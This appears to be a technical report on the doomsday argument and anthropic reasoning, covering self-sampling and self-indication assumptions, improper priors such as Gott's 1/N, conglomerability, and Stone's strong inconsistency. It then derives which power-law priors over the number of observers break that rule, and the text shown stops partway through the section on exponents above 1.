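# Flat and improper priors over future observers: conglomerability and anthropic forecasts about advanced AI

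## How a birth rank is turned into a forecast

The doomsday argument is probabilistic reasoning about how many people will ever live. About 60 billion humans have lived so far, you are one of them, and you know of no reason why your place in the order of births should be unusual. If humanity settled the galaxy, your place would be extremely unusual, because nearly everyone would be born after you. People who accept the argument conclude that such a future is much less likely than it first seemed. The physicist Brandon Carter had the idea in the early 1980s but did not publish it. The philosopher John Leslie published it in 1989, and the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott arrived at his own version in 1993.

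Philosophers classify the argument as anthropic reasoning, the study of what people may infer from the fact that they exist, and from where and when they exist. It bears on advanced AI because the outcomes people discuss range from extinction to a vast population spread through space, and these differ widely in how many observers they contain. Any such forecast also needs a prior, which is an opinion about the total number of observers that doesn't take your own position into account. Some commonly used priors are not probability distributions, because they do not add up to one.

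N is the total number of observers who will ever live, and n is your birth rank, your place in the order of births.

### From urns to people

Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, explains the arithmetic with a two-urn example adapted from Leslie. One urn holds balls numbered 1 to 10, and the other holds balls numbered 1 to 1,000. You pick an urn at random and cannot tell which you have. Your prior is the probability you give each possibility before drawing a ball, which here is 1/2. You then draw ball number 7. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the chance of seeing what you saw if that hypothesis is true. Here it is 1/10 for the small urn and 1/1,000 for the large one. By Bayes's theorem, your posterior, the probability you should have after the draw, is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. The odds are therefore 100 to 1 in favor of the small urn, which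 gives it a posterior of about 99%.

Any number up to 10 would give the same odds as the 7, and any higher number would rule out the small urn. With N balls in the urn, the likelihood of drawing number n is 1/N if N is at least n, and zero otherwise.

Carter and Leslie put whole human histories in place of the urns. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument*, works through a case with only two possible totals, 200 billion people or 200 trillion. Suppose that asteroids, wars and everything else you know about leave you 99% confident of the larger total, with 1% for the smaller. Your birth rank is about 60 billion, which fits either history, so the likelihoods are 1 in 200 billion and 1 in 200 trillion. The smaller total gains on the larger by a factor of 1,000:

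prior odds 1 : 99, times 1,000 : 1, gives posterior odds 1,000 : 99

That is a probability of about 91% for the smaller total. Bostrom starts from 5% and ends at about 98%. Someone who started from 0.1% would end at even odds. The odds shift by the same factor of 1,000 each time, so the result depends on the starting probability. This is why Leslie offered the argument as a reason to worry more about extinction and never as proof that it is near. Estimates of how many humans have lived so far differ by tens of billions, but for these two totals any rank below 200 billion gives the same odds.

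### Who counts as a ball

To get the likelihood 1/N, the argument needs a principle such as Bostrom's self-sampling assumption (SSA). Under SSA, you reason as if you were a random member of a set of observers, called your reference class, counting only those who actually exist. SSA is a rule for setting one kind of conditional probability, the chance of being a given observer in a world of a given description. Bostrom and Ćirković stress in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* that it involves no physical lottery.

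The rule is incomplete until we say who belongs to the reference class, and the answer can change the result. The cosmologist Ken Olum (2000) gives an example in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*. God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates ten humans in rooms 1 to 10, and on tails he adds 990 chimpanzees in rooms 11 to 1,000. You know that you are a human in one of the first ten rooms. If chimpanzees belong to your reference class, you had a 99% chance of being one on tails, so SSA makes heads about 99% likely. If they do not belong, your room number is not evidence about the coin, and the probability of heads stays at 1/2.

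Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, think this worry is overblown. They treat everything a person remembers as evidence, and multiply the chance that someone with exactly those memories exists by the chance that you are that person out of everyone in the reference class. If your memories include your birth rank, the first chance is the same tiny constant for every N large enough to contain you, and the second is 1/N, so the likelihood is the same as in the doomsday argument. To test the choice of reference class, they compare *Homo sapiens* with the whole genus *Homo*. The chance of being you among all members of the genus equals the fraction of the genus that is *sapiens* times the chance of being you among *sapiens*. Your evidence therefore bears on both totals, with a factor of 1/N for each, and you may use either class as long as it includes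 everyone your question is about.

That addresses the worry that two classes will give contradictory answers to the same question, but it helps less with choosing the question. Brewer and colleagues grant that a wider class brings a larger birth rank and therefore a larger forecast for that class, so anyone who asks how long "we" will last still has to specify which class "we" refers to.

### Gott's interval and the prior behind it

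Gott (1993), in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, made a forecast without comparing hypotheses. If you observe something at a moment that is not special, there is a 95% chance that you are in the middle 95% of its history. At the start of that stretch, 1/40 of the history is past and 39/40 is to come, so the future is 39 times as long as the past. At the end, the future is 1/39 as long as the past. These are the limits of Gott's 95% interval. *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, so the interval gives it between 5,100 years and 7.8 million years more.

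If the population grows, most people live late in the history, so years are the wrong unit of time. Bostrom therefore restates the argument in births, and with 60 billion past births the forecast is between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion future ones. A one-sided version is simpler and more useful here. There is a 95% chance that you are not among the first 5% of all people, and if you are not, the total number of people, N, is at most 20 times your birth rank, n. This report calls that limit the twentyfold bound. For a rank of 60 billion, it is 1.2 trillion people.

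Gott has tested the rule on many things, including the 313 heads of state and government in power on 27 May 1993. By July 2003, the 95% interval had held for 295 of them and failed for 17, with one case undecided. But the rule as he first stated it uses only a thing's age and ignores anything else you know about it. Bostrom gives the example of a terrorist who has explosives in the truck and plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight, and who would be foolish to forecast its survival from its age. A Bayesian also has to start with a prior, and the random-position argument has no explicit one.

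When critics pointed this out, Gott supplied a prior. He took it from a problem of the statistician Harold Jeffreys, in which a traveller arrives in a strange town, sees a tram with the number 100, and wonders how many trams the town has. Jeffreys gave each possible total a weight proportional to one over that total. Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*, sets out the same steps for births, treating N as a continuous quantity:

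prior 1/N, times likelihood 1/N, gives a posterior proportional to 1/N² for N ≥ n

The area under 1/N² from n upwards is 1/n, so the normalised posterior is n/N², and the probability that N exceeds any value x above n is n/x. At x = 20n this probability is 5%, which matches the twentyfold bound exactly. For the traveller, n = 100, so there is a 50% chance of at least 200 trams and a 10% chance of at least 1,000.

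The posterior is a proper probability distribution, but the prior is not, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit and no constant can scale it down to one. The prior gives totals between a billion and ten billion the same weight as totals between ten billion and a hundred billion, and the same again to each of the infinitely many tenfold ranges above that. A prior whose weights have an infinite sum is called improper. A flat prior, which gives every value of N the same weight, is also improper if N has no upper limit. The word "flat" is not always used this way. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) applies it to 1/N, which is flat across orders of magnitude but falls steeply across values of N. Statisticians often accept an improper prior when it leads to a proper posterior, as 1/N does here.

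Olum does not think this is good enough. If the total weight is infinite, any finite range of lifetimes has a zero share of it. Gott saw the Berlin Wall in 1969, eight years after it went up. Olum argues that if, on the day it was built, you would have given the Wall any chance above zero of lasting more than one year and less than a hundred, you do not hold Gott's prior.

Olum also offers an explanation for Gott's good record. Gott ignores the fact that a long-lived thing is more likely than a short-lived one to be around when you happen to look. Olum collected the running times of two decades of Broadway shows and found that they do not follow Gott's prior. Beyond a peak at 50 to 100 days, though, their frequency falls off roughly as T^−1.7, where T is the total running time. This is close to the 1/T² that Gott gets by using an unrealistic prior and neglecting the selection effect, so the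 two mistakes largely offset each other for long-running shows. On this account, Gott's successes reflect how the running times of shows are distributed, and they don't support 1/N as a prior for the number of humans.

### The cancellation

Olum's main objection goes deeper and applies to Carter and Leslie as well. Before you consider your birth rank, he says, you should consider that you exist at all. A history with more people in it offers more chances to be someone. This is the self-indication assumption (SIA): take your existence as evidence for more observers, by multiplying each hypothesis's prior by its number of observers. Write P(N) for the prior. For every N ≥ n,

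P(N | n) ∝ P(N) × N × 1/N = P(N)

and the doomsday shift is gone. In the case of the two totals, odds of 1 to 99 against the smaller become 1 to 99,000 once you take your existence into account, and your birth rank brings them back to 1 to 99. The chance of an early end is whatever your knowledge of asteroids and wars made it. The physicist Dennis Dieks first suggested the move in 1992, and Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994), in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, showed that the cancellation is exact.

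Both sides accept the algebra but disagree about whether to multiply by N. Olum reduces the disagreement to which of two experiments being born resembles. In both, a fair coin decides whether ten people or a thousand go into numbered rooms. In the lottery version, the experimenter draws her subjects at random from a huge pool of volunteers that includes you. Finding yourself in a room then makes the group of a thousand 99% likely, and learning that your room is one of the first ten brings the probability back to 1/2. In the guaranteed version, she has promised you a place whichever way the coin falls. Being in a room is then no evidence about the coin, and learning that your room is one of the first ten makes the group of ten 99% likely. Olum expects both sides to agree on these answers.

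Olum says birth is like the lottery. In that version, everyone in a room can reason as you do. A guarantee that holds on either outcome can cover at most ten people, so when there are a thousand subjects, the rest must have started from different information. To liken birth to the guaranteed version, you have to suppose that you were bound to exist but most of your fellow humans were not. This is a good argument against picturing SSA as a promise made to you, but a defender of SSA can reject that picture and say that before you existed there was nobody in any pool.

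### The presumptuous philosopher

The best-known objection to SIA is a thought experiment by Bostrom. Physicists have two candidates for a final theory, and the evidence so far supports them equally. One theory implies that the cosmos contains a trillion trillion observers, the other a trillion trillion trillion. A simple experiment would decide between them, but a philosopher who accepts SIA tells the physicists not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. Bostrom and Ćirković regard this conclusion as close to a refutation of any principle that leads to it.

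Olum accepts the conclusion. If everyone agreed on a theory in which universes of both sizes exist, he argues, they would expect to be in a large one, and he sees no reason to treat possible observers differently from actual ones. Carlsmith (2022) similarly argues in *A Stranger Priority?* that SIA is the better of the two views and that its defenders should consider accepting the philosopher's counterintuitive verdict. Olum also suggests a way the verdict might be avoided, using the example of a stranger who asks for a dollar today and promises a larger sum tomorrow. If you would refuse however large the sum, your trust must shrink at least as fast as the sum grows. Perhaps a theory's prior probability should likewise be inversely proportional to the size of the universe it describes, which would cancel the philosopher's factor of a trillion.

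Bostrom and Ćirković find no such aversion to large universes among cosmologists, and they change the story so that the aversion would not help. Both theories now describe a cosmos of the same size, but under one of them it has a trillion times as many observers. The philosopher bets on this crowded theory and loses when an experiment favors the sparse one. The experiment had a one-in-a-million chance of misleading everyone, so he still gives the sparse theory odds of only one in a million and takes the same bet again.

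Penalising theories for their number of observers instead of their size would also block the presumptuous philosopher's argument, but it would bring back the doomsday argument. The penalty contributes a factor of 1/N, SIA a factor of N, and the birth rank another 1/N. Multiplied by the prior P(N), these give P(N)/N, which returns the smaller total to a probability of 91%. Someone who adopts SIA to escape doomsday therefore cannot also use this penalty against the presumptuous philosopher, and has to accept his conclusion or find another way to answer him. Not everyone agrees that SIA provides the escape. Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, averages over the ways in which observers might be distributed in space, and finds that a preference for more observers overall does not change the estimate for the local population. He gets a doomsday-like result with or without SIA, a risk of global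 catastrophe of about 0.2% a year for the coming century.

Updating with SIA gives you back your original prior, without the totals too small to include you. If that prior was a considered judgement about asteroids and wars, the result is a forecast. If it was Gott's 1/N, you are left with weights of 1/N on every total from n upwards. Their sum is still infinite, so they give no probability, 95% or otherwise, that N is below 20n or any other bound. Gott replies that the extra factor of N belongs only with priors built from data, such as a known distribution of town sizes, and not with a vague prior like Jeffreys's. SSA with the 1/N prior does produce a proper posterior, and so a definite probability for the 20n bound. That probability is 95% for every possible birth rank, even though the prior weights behind it were never probabilities. This raises the issue of conglomerability, the rule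 that if every possible answer to a question would leave your probability for a claim within some range, it should lie in that range now. The next question is what happens to this rule when the prior over N does not sum to one.

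## What conglomerability requires and how it fails

Suppose a doctor doesn't know which of three strains of a virus her patient has, but she would put his chance of recovery between 70% and 90% whichever it is. If she then tells him that his chance is 50%, she breaks the rule of conglomerability, because that is lower than the chance she would give him for any of the strains.

The three strains form a partition, a list of exclusive possibilities of which exactly one is true. Call its members E₁, E₂ and so on, and write P(C | E₁) for the probability of a claim C given that E₁ is true. A probability P is conglomerable in that partition if, for every claim C and every pair of bounds a and b:

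if a ≤ P(C | Eᵢ) ≤ b for every i, then a ≤ P(C) ≤ b

The definition mentions a particular partition because P can obey the rule in one partition and break it in another.

If the partition is finite, nobody who follows the ordinary rules of probability can break this one. C can come true together with E₁, or together with E₂, and so on up to the last member, Eₖ. These cases exclude one another, so their probabilities add up to P(C). The probability of C and Eᵢ together is P(C | Eᵢ) times P(Eᵢ), which gives the law of total probability:

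P(C) = P(C | E₁) P(E₁) + … + P(C | Eₖ) P(Eₖ)

The weights P(E₁) to P(Eₖ) add up to 1 because exactly one member is true, so P(C) is a weighted average of the conditional probabilities. Raising every conditional probability to b cannot lower this average and makes it equal b, so P(C) is at most b. By the same reasoning, it is at least a. If the doctor gives the strains probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, with recovery rates of 70%, 80% and 90%, she must tell her patient that the chance of recovery is 77%.

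The proof needs the weights to add up to exactly 1. Over an infinite partition they may not.

### A fair lottery over all the integers

Everyone agrees that probabilities add up over finitely many exclusive events. Most of mathematical probability also assumes countable additivity, which extends this to infinite sequences. If H₁, H₂, H₃, … exclude one another, the probability that one of them is true is P(H₁) + P(H₂) + P(H₃) + … With this axiom, the weights over an infinite sequence of possibilities still add up to 1, and the proof above still works. Stewart and Nielsen (2021) state in *Conglomerability, Disintegrability, and the Comparative Principle* that a probability is conglomerable in all countable partitions if and only if it is countably additive. A partition is countable if you can number its members 1, 2, 3 and so on. Totals and birth ranks are whole numbers, so the doomsday argument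 needs only countable partitions.

Countable additivity rules out a uniform probability over all the positive integers, as the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti illustrated with a lottery. The lottery has one ticket for each positive integer, and every ticket has the same probability p of winning. If p is above zero, however small, then any collection of more than 1/p tickets has a chance above 1 of containing the winner, which is impossible. So p must be zero. But then, by countable additivity, the chance that some ticket wins is a sum of infinitely many zeros, which is zero, even though some ticket is certain to win.

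De Finetti accepted the lottery and rejected countable additivity. Bartha (2004), in *Countable Additivity and the de Finetti Lottery*, reports his complaint that a supposedly formal axiom compels you to put practically all your probability on some finite set of tickets, whether or not you have any reason to favor them. Some philosophers reply that nobody could run the lottery, because any physical way of picking an integer would favor smaller integers. Bartha doubts that this settles what you may believe. If you pick at random between two coins that look alike, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other tails 90% of the time, you know that your coin is not fair, but your probability for heads should still be 1/2. He regards the dispute about mechanisms as a stalemate.

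### Two integers

One example uses two numbers, A and B, drawn independently from de Finetti's lottery. In *The Extent of Non-Conglomerability of Finitely Additive Probabilities*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1984) trace this example to the French mathematician Paul Lévy.

Suppose you learn that A is 7. B fails to be larger only if it is one of the numbers from 1 to 7. Each of these has probability zero, so even for de Finetti their total probability is zero, and B is larger with probability 1. The same holds for any other value of A, since only finitely many positive integers lie below it. Conglomerability in the partition by the value of A therefore requires you to be certain, before you learn A, that B is larger. But by the same argument, conglomerability in the partition by the value of B requires you to be certain that A is larger.

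You cannot be certain of both, so the rule fails in at least one of these partitions. If you treat the two draws alike, "B is larger" and "A is larger" are equally probable, so each has probability at most 1/2 and the rule fails in both partitions.

With ordinary probabilities, independence fixes the probability that B is larger, but here it is compatible with any value from 0 to 1. Independence gives the probability that A falls in one set and B in another, by multiplication, but "B is larger" can't be built out of finitely many such events. Any such event that guarantees B is larger limits A to finitely many values, and any that guarantees B is not larger limits B to finitely many values, so all of these events have probability zero.

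The example also conditions on events of probability zero, such as A being 7, where conditional probabilities cannot be computed by division. Schervish and colleagues treat conditional probabilities as basic in such cases and require them to be consistent with one another. Dubins (1975), in *Finitely Additive Conditional Probabilities, Conglomerability and Disintegrations*, had shown that this is always possible. The problem also arises without conditioning on such events. Howson (2024), in *Beyond finite additivity*, discusses an example Dubins sent to de Finetti in which the conditional probabilities can be computed by ordinary division.

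A screen displays a positive integer. You think there is a 50% chance that it came from de Finetti's lottery, and a 50% chance that someone tossed a fair coin until it landed heads and displayed the number of tosses. The coin produces the number n with probability 1/2ⁿ and the lottery produces it with probability zero. Your probability of seeing n is therefore half of 1/2ⁿ, which is positive and comes entirely from the coin. Whatever number appears, by Bayes's theorem you will be certain that it came from the coin, yet before you look you are only 50% confident of that. This can happen because the probabilities of the individual numbers, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, add up to only 1/2, whereas the weights in an average must add up to 1.

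### The theorem of 1984

In the screen example, the probability of the coin rises by exactly the weight that is missing, and Schervish and colleagues proved something general about this. Any finitely additive probability P splits, in just one way, into a mixture

P = αP₁ + βP₂, with α + β = 1

where P₁ is countably additive and P₂ is purely finitely additive, meaning that it has no countably additive part at all. On the screen, P₁ is the coin, P₂ is the lottery and β is 1/2. Learning the answer to a question with countably many answers can never be sure to move the probability of a claim in one direction by more than β. This limit is also the best possible. If β is above zero, then for any margin ε, however small, there are a claim C and a countable partition E₁, E₂, … such that

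P(C) − P(C | Eᵢ) > β − ε for every i

A merely finitely additive probability P fails conglomerability in some countable partition if it takes infinitely many different values and covers a σ-field, which is a family of events closed under "not" and countable "or". If P takes only finitely many values, the proof also requires P to cover every set of outcomes and to have consistent conditional probabilities even where the condition has probability zero. Giving probabilities to fewer events doesn't escape the problem, because any finitely additive probability on a smaller family can be extended to a σ-field, and if the extension is merely finitely additive, it will fail conglomerability there.

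For de Finetti's lottery, β is 1. So there is some claim you are almost certain of now, and some question whose answer, whatever it is, would make you almost certain that the claim is false.

The theorem leaves open which question a given probability breaks the rule for. In the main case of the proof, Schervish and colleagues build the partition to suit the claim, combining a small piece of C with a much larger piece of its opposite in every member. The resulting partition may correspond to a question that nobody would ask. They also prove that, for any finite list of partitions chosen beforehand, some merely finitely additive probability obeys the rule in all of them. Their example is not much like a fair lottery, since it gives every event a probability of either 0 or 1, but it shows that a merely finitely additive probability need not break the rule for the question one cares about. Anyone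 who claims that a prior over N breaks the rule when people learn their birth ranks therefore has to check the birth-rank partition itself.

Averaging two opinions that break the rule can even produce one that obeys it. Suppose a card is either red or blue and has a positive integer on it. Ann thinks that red cards get their numbers from the coin and blue cards from the lottery, and Bob thinks the reverse. Both give red a probability of 1/2. On seeing any number, Ann would become certain that the card is red and Bob that it is blue, so both break the rule. The average of their opinions gives red a probability of 1/2 both before and after you see the number. The construction comes from Schervish and colleagues, who use it to show that opinions that all obey the rule in a given partition can have an average that breaks it, and vice versa.

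### Four ways to read an improper prior

Conglomerability doesn't yet apply to Gott's prior, because improper weights are not probabilities, even finitely additive ones. Bayes's theorem can often produce conditional probabilities from them, but conglomerability compares those with an unconditional probability, which the weights don't provide. The unconditional probability that N is even, for example, would be infinity divided by infinity. An improper prior therefore can't violate conglomerability until someone interprets it, and there are at least four ways to do that.

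De Finetti keeps the total probability at 1 and gives up countable additivity. *Coherent Inferences and Improper Priors* (Berti and Rigo, 1994) studies merely finitely additive probabilities that match an improper prior by giving probability zero to every set of finite weight. Reading a flat prior this way gives de Finetti's lottery. You can then put a probability on any claim about N, but by the 1984 theorem, conglomerability will fail in some partition.

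You also lose much of what was in the prior. The flat prior and the 1/N prior disagree about how a total of ten compares with a total of a thousand, but on this reading both totals have probability zero under either prior. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié (2021), in *Improper versus finitely additive distributions as limits of countably additive probabilities*, show how loosely improper priors correspond to finitely additive probabilities. Given any sequence of ordinary priors whose probability in every finite range shrinks to zero, and any improper prior, they can construct a second sequence that converges to that improper prior and has exactly the same merely finitely additive limits as the first. The improper prior captures the relative weights inside finite ranges, while the finitely additive probability captures how the rest escapes to infinity. Even the word "uniform" becomes ambiguous.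 If you spread probability evenly over the numbers from 0 to n and let n grow, the even numbers end up with probability 1/2. If you instead spread it evenly over growing sets that add even numbers much faster than odd ones, the even numbers end up with probability 1, although every integer is eventually included.

A more common approach is to treat the improper prior as the limit of priors with cutoffs. Let A and B be uniform over the numbers from 1 to M. Given A = a, B is larger with probability (M − a)/M, and averaging this over all the values of a gives

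P(B > A) = (M − 1)/(2M)

With M = 1,000, B is larger with probability 99.3% given that A is 7, 1% given that A is 990, and 49.95% overall. Every prior in the sequence is an ordinary probability and satisfies conglomerability. As M grows, the conditional probability tends to 1 for every fixed a, while the unconditional probability tends to 1/2. The conflict appears only when you compare the two limits. At each finite M, values of a close to M keep the average down, but the conditional limits miss their effect because any fixed a becomes small relative to M as M grows.

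Under this reading, countable additivity and conglomerability hold as long as the cutoff is in place. But it doesn't give a single probability once the cutoff is removed, because the limit can depend on how the cutoffs grow. If A runs up to M and B up to M², both priors still flatten out as M grows, but the probability that B is larger now tends to 1.

You could also give every ticket the same infinitesimal probability, a number above zero but smaller than 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and every other such fraction. Bartha notes that these probabilities can be made to add up to 1 in an extended sense of addition, even though any finite number of them has an infinitesimal sum. Each ticket then has a nonzero chance of winning, so you can condition on A being 7 by ordinary division. But the probabilities are no longer real numbers, and their infinite sums no longer work in the usual way. The rule also still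 fails, because given that A is 7, B has only an infinitesimal chance of being 7 or less, so B is larger with a probability above 99%. The same is true for every other positive integer A might be, and by the same reasoning, given any value of B, A is larger with a probability above 99%.

In *Why Countable Additivity?*, Easwaran adapts another objection, which the philosopher Alexander Pruss raised against infinitesimal probabilities. It compares the lottery with a game in which the winning number is the number of coin tosses needed to get heads. Each ticket number n has probability 1/2ⁿ in the coin game but only an infinitesimal probability in the lottery. Every ticket holder would therefore gain by switching to the coin game, although each game has exactly one winner. Easwaran also applies the objection to de Finetti's assignment of probability zero to each ticket.

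The fourth reading does without the unconditional probability. In the 1950s the Hungarian mathematician Alfréd Rényi developed a theory that starts from conditional probabilities. Write w(S) for the total weight of a set S. For any set T whose weight is finite and above zero,

P(S | T) = w(S and T) / w(T)

An improper prior still gives probabilities once you condition on a set of finite total weight. Within such a set the probabilities are countably additive, and multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change them. The flat and 1/N priors also remain distinct. If you know that N is 1 or 2, the flat prior makes the two equally likely, while the 1/N prior gives 1 a probability of 2/3. But when the whole space has infinite weight, no event has a probability until you condition on something, so conglomerability has nothing to constrain. The two-integer example can't be set up, because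 a flat prior over pairs gives infinite weight to the set of pairs in which A is 7, and so "B is larger, given that A is 7" has no probability either.

Bartha defends a similar position in terms of betting. You can regard any two tickets as equally likely, and trade a bet on one for a bet on the other, without having a betting rate for either alone. Countable additivity then has nothing to apply to, so you haven't violated it. But such a prior alone doesn't give a probability that N is below a trillion.

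### Strong inconsistency

In 1976 the statistician Mervyn Stone described a conflict that you can find in an improper prior without choosing among these readings. In a statistical problem there is an unknown parameter θ and an observation x. The model provides probabilities given each θ, and the prior, through Bayes's theorem, provides probabilities given each x. Eaton and Freedman, in *Dutch book against some 'objective' priors*, give the definition. The inferences are strongly inconsistent if there are a bounded quantity f, which may depend on both θ and x, and a fixed gap ε above zero such that

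(expected value of f given x) + ε < (expected value of f given θ), for every x and every θ

If f is 1 when some event happens and 0 otherwise, its expected values are the event's probabilities. Strong inconsistency then means that the event's probability given every parameter value is at least ε higher than its probability given every observation.

Druilhet (2017) works through Stone's own example, known as Flatland, in *On the Flatland paradox and limiting arguments*. Someone repeatedly rolls a fair four-sided die marked a, b, a⁻¹ and b⁻¹ and writes down the results, erasing both symbols whenever one comes directly after its inverse. At some point the string is θ, which you don't see. You see only x, the string after one more roll. The question is whether that last roll made the string longer or shorter.

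If θ is not empty, three of the four faces lengthen it, so the probability of lengthening is 3/4. If θ is empty, the probability is 1. Now suppose we put a flat prior on all possible strings and condition on x instead. If x is not empty, four strings could have led to it in one roll, one of them a symbol shorter than x and three a symbol longer. The four have equal prior weight, and each would produce x with probability 1/4, so the probability that the last roll lengthened the string is 1/4. If x is empty, the probability is 0. The probability of lengthening is therefore at least 3/4 given any θ and at most 1/4 given any x.

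Conglomerability will now fail whatever unconditional probability you give to lengthening, because it requires at least 3/4 in the partition by θ and at most 1/4 in the partition by x. The two-integer example failed in the same way, with A and B in place of θ and x. An improper prior can't break conglomerability on its own, but if it is strongly inconsistent, anyone who completes it with an unconditional probability will break the rule. Conglomerability can also fail without strong inconsistency. It did in the example with the number on the screen, where your probability for the coin was sure to rise from 1/2 to 1. That example has no strong inconsistency because you are certain of the coin after seeing any number, so the expected value of f given the coin is an average of its expected values given each number, and an average cannot exceed all of them.

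Druilhet traces the conflict in Flatland to what the flat prior implies about string length. There are 4 strings of one symbol, 12 of two, and three times as many with each further symbol. A prior that weights every string equally therefore puts nine times as much total weight on strings one symbol longer than x as on strings one symbol shorter. Druilhet also tries a prior that is flat over lengths and divides each length's weight evenly among its strings. This prior is improper too, but for any x of at least two symbols it gives lengthening a probability of 3/4, which agrees with the model. So an improper prior does not have to produce the conflict.

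A cutoff restores the rule. If the prior is uniform over all strings of at most M symbols, the observed string has M or M + 1 symbols with a probability of about 2/3, and the last roll must have lengthened any such string. Otherwise the probability of lengthening is still 1/4, or zero for an empty string. The average is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/4, which is 3/4, as it should be. However large M is, the agreement depends on observing strings of M or M + 1 symbols. Druilhet points out that a statistician who sets M far above any length she seriously expects will expect never to see such a string. For the observations she does expect, the conflict is as bad as without the cutoff.

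Eaton and Freedman prove that strong inconsistency occurs exactly when an opponent has a system of bets against you with a positive expected gain whatever θ is. In Flatland, suppose a ticket pays a dollar if the last roll lengthened the string. Before seeing x, you should pay 75 cents for it, since it is worth at least that given any θ. After seeing x, you should be happy to sell it for 25 cents, whatever x is. Eaton and Freedman's main example is a prior that Jeffreys recommended, and many Bayesians adopted, for several normally distributed quantities with unknown variances and correlations. They show that this prior is strongly inconsistent.

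Some other improper priors avoid this failure. *Coherent Inference from Improper Priors and from Finitely Additive Priors* (Heath and Sudderth, 1989) gives conditions under which the posteriors from an improper prior are coherent, which rules out betting losses of this kind. To find out whether a given prior over the number of observers, N, gives coherent posteriors, you have to do the calculation for that prior, with N as the parameter and the birth rank n as the observation.

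## Which priors over the number of observers break the rule

To look for a conflict like the one in Flatland, we need a claim that involves both the total N and your birth rank n, such as the twentyfold bound, N ≤ 20n. Nobody seems to have published this test for the doomsday argument, so the derivation below is our own, though it uses published theorems where they apply.

The priors to test are power laws, which give N a weight proportional to N^−k. The flat prior has k = 0 and Gott's prior has k = 1. Everything here assumes SSA. (SIA multiplies each weight by N, which lowers k by one and so turns Gott's prior into the flat one.)

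### The bound from both sides

Suppose first that you know N. The bound fails only if your rank is below N/20, and fewer than one rank in twenty is that low. If N is 100, the bound fails for ranks 1 to 4 and holds for the other 96. If N is a million, it fails for 49,999 ranks. If N is 20 or less, it can't fail. So the bound has a probability above 95% given any value of N, whatever the prior.

Now suppose that you know n instead. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood 1/N gives

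P(N | n) ∝ N^−(k+1), for N ≥ n

Kopf and colleagues derived the same posterior in 1994, with a largest allowed total, to illustrate how the doomsday argument depends on the prior. When n is large, we can replace the sum of these weights by the area under a curve. For k above 0, the area from x upwards is x^−k/k, so

P(N > x | n) ≈ (n/x)^k

and the twentyfold bound has a probability of about 1 − 20^−k. The rank has dropped out, so the answer is the same for every large n.

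| Exponent k | Posterior weight of N given n | Probability of the bound given any N | Probability of the bound given a large n | Upper limit on N with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (flat) | 1/N, with an infinite sum | above 95% | tends to 0 as the cutoff grows | none |
| 0.5 | 1/N^1.5 | above 95% | 78% | 400n |
| 1 (Gott) | 1/N² | above 95% | 95% | 20n |

The last column comes from solving (n/x)^k = 5% for x, which gives n × 20^(1/k). Benétreau-Dupin considers exponents above 1 and says that this limit grows without bound as the exponent falls towards 1. By the formula, the limit approaches 20n as k falls towards 1 and grows without bound only as k approaches 0.

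When k = 0.5, conglomerability requires the bound to have an unconditional probability of at least 95% in the partition by N, but at most 83% in the partition by n. The figure of 78% is for large ranks. For small ranks the sum differs noticeably from the area, and the probability is highest at rank 1, where it is 83%. The probabilities given N and given n therefore differ by at least 12 percentage points for every N and every n. This is strong inconsistency, so no unconditional probability for the bound can satisfy the rule in both partitions.

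The twentyfold bound is not enough to show that every exponent k below 1 breaks the rule. With k = 0.9, the probability that N is at most 20n, given n, is 93% at large ranks but 96% at rank 1, which falls within the range of probabilities given N. A wider bound removes this overlap. The probability that N is at most 1,000n is above 99.9% given any N, but at most 99.88% given any n. A wide enough bound works for any k between 0 and 1.

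If everyone who ever lives uses the prior with k = 0.5 to calculate the chance that they are among the first 5% of people, those with a large birth rank will each get 22%. But at most 5% of people can be that early, however long history lasts. With Gott's prior, those with a large birth rank get 5%.

### The flat prior

The flat prior does worse. Given your rank, the weights on N are 1/N from n upwards, and their sum is infinite, so there is no posterior at all. We can still impose a cutoff M and see what happens as it grows. The area under 1/N is ln 20 between n and 20n, and ln(M/n) between n and M. For any M above 20n,

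P(N ≤ 20n | n) ≈ ln 20 / ln(M/n)

If M is a million times your rank, the probability that you are not among the first 5% is 22%, and it tends to zero as M increases. In the limit, everyone who knows their rank is certain that they are among the first 5%, and even among the first billionth, since the same calculation works for any multiple of n. The flat prior therefore fails in the partition that the doomsday argument uses, and it makes the future too large.

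While the cutoff M is in place, the prior is proper and the rule holds, so the probability that the bound is true, averaged over ranks, must be 95%. Ranks above M/20 contribute 80 percentage points of this, because the flat prior gives you an 80% chance of having such a rank and the bound is then certain, since N can't exceed M. Lower ranks have the remaining 20% of the probability, but the bound is often false for them, so they contribute only 15 points. As M grows, M/20 eventually exceeds any fixed rank, and so do the ranks that contribute most of the average.

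The closest published example comes from statistics, in Heath and Sudderth's *On Finitely Additive Priors, Coherence, and Extended Admissibility* (1976). An observation x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5θ and 1.5θ, where θ is an unknown positive number. As with birth ranks, a larger parameter spreads the possible observations over a wider range. Given θ, there is a 50% chance that x is at least as large as θ. But with a flat prior on θ, the probability that x is at least as large as θ, given x, is ln 1.5/ln 3, about 37%, whatever x is.

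The flat prior also leads to bad estimates of θ in this example. Heath and Sudderth score an estimate by its error as a fraction of the estimate. The flat prior gives an estimate of 4x/3, but 2x/√3, about 1.15x, does better on average for every possible θ. They leave open which improper priors avoid such problems in general. If we use a prior of 1/θ in the same calculation, the probability that x is at least θ becomes 50% given every x, which matches the probability given every θ. The estimate becomes 2x/√3, which is the best multiple of x.

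### Exponents above 1

When k is above 1, the weights have a finite sum, so the prior is an ordinary probability distribution and satisfies conglomerability in every countable partition. At first sight, though, its conditional probabilities seem to violate conglomerability. With k = 2, for example, the bound has a probability of 99.75% given any large rank, but about 95% given any large total.

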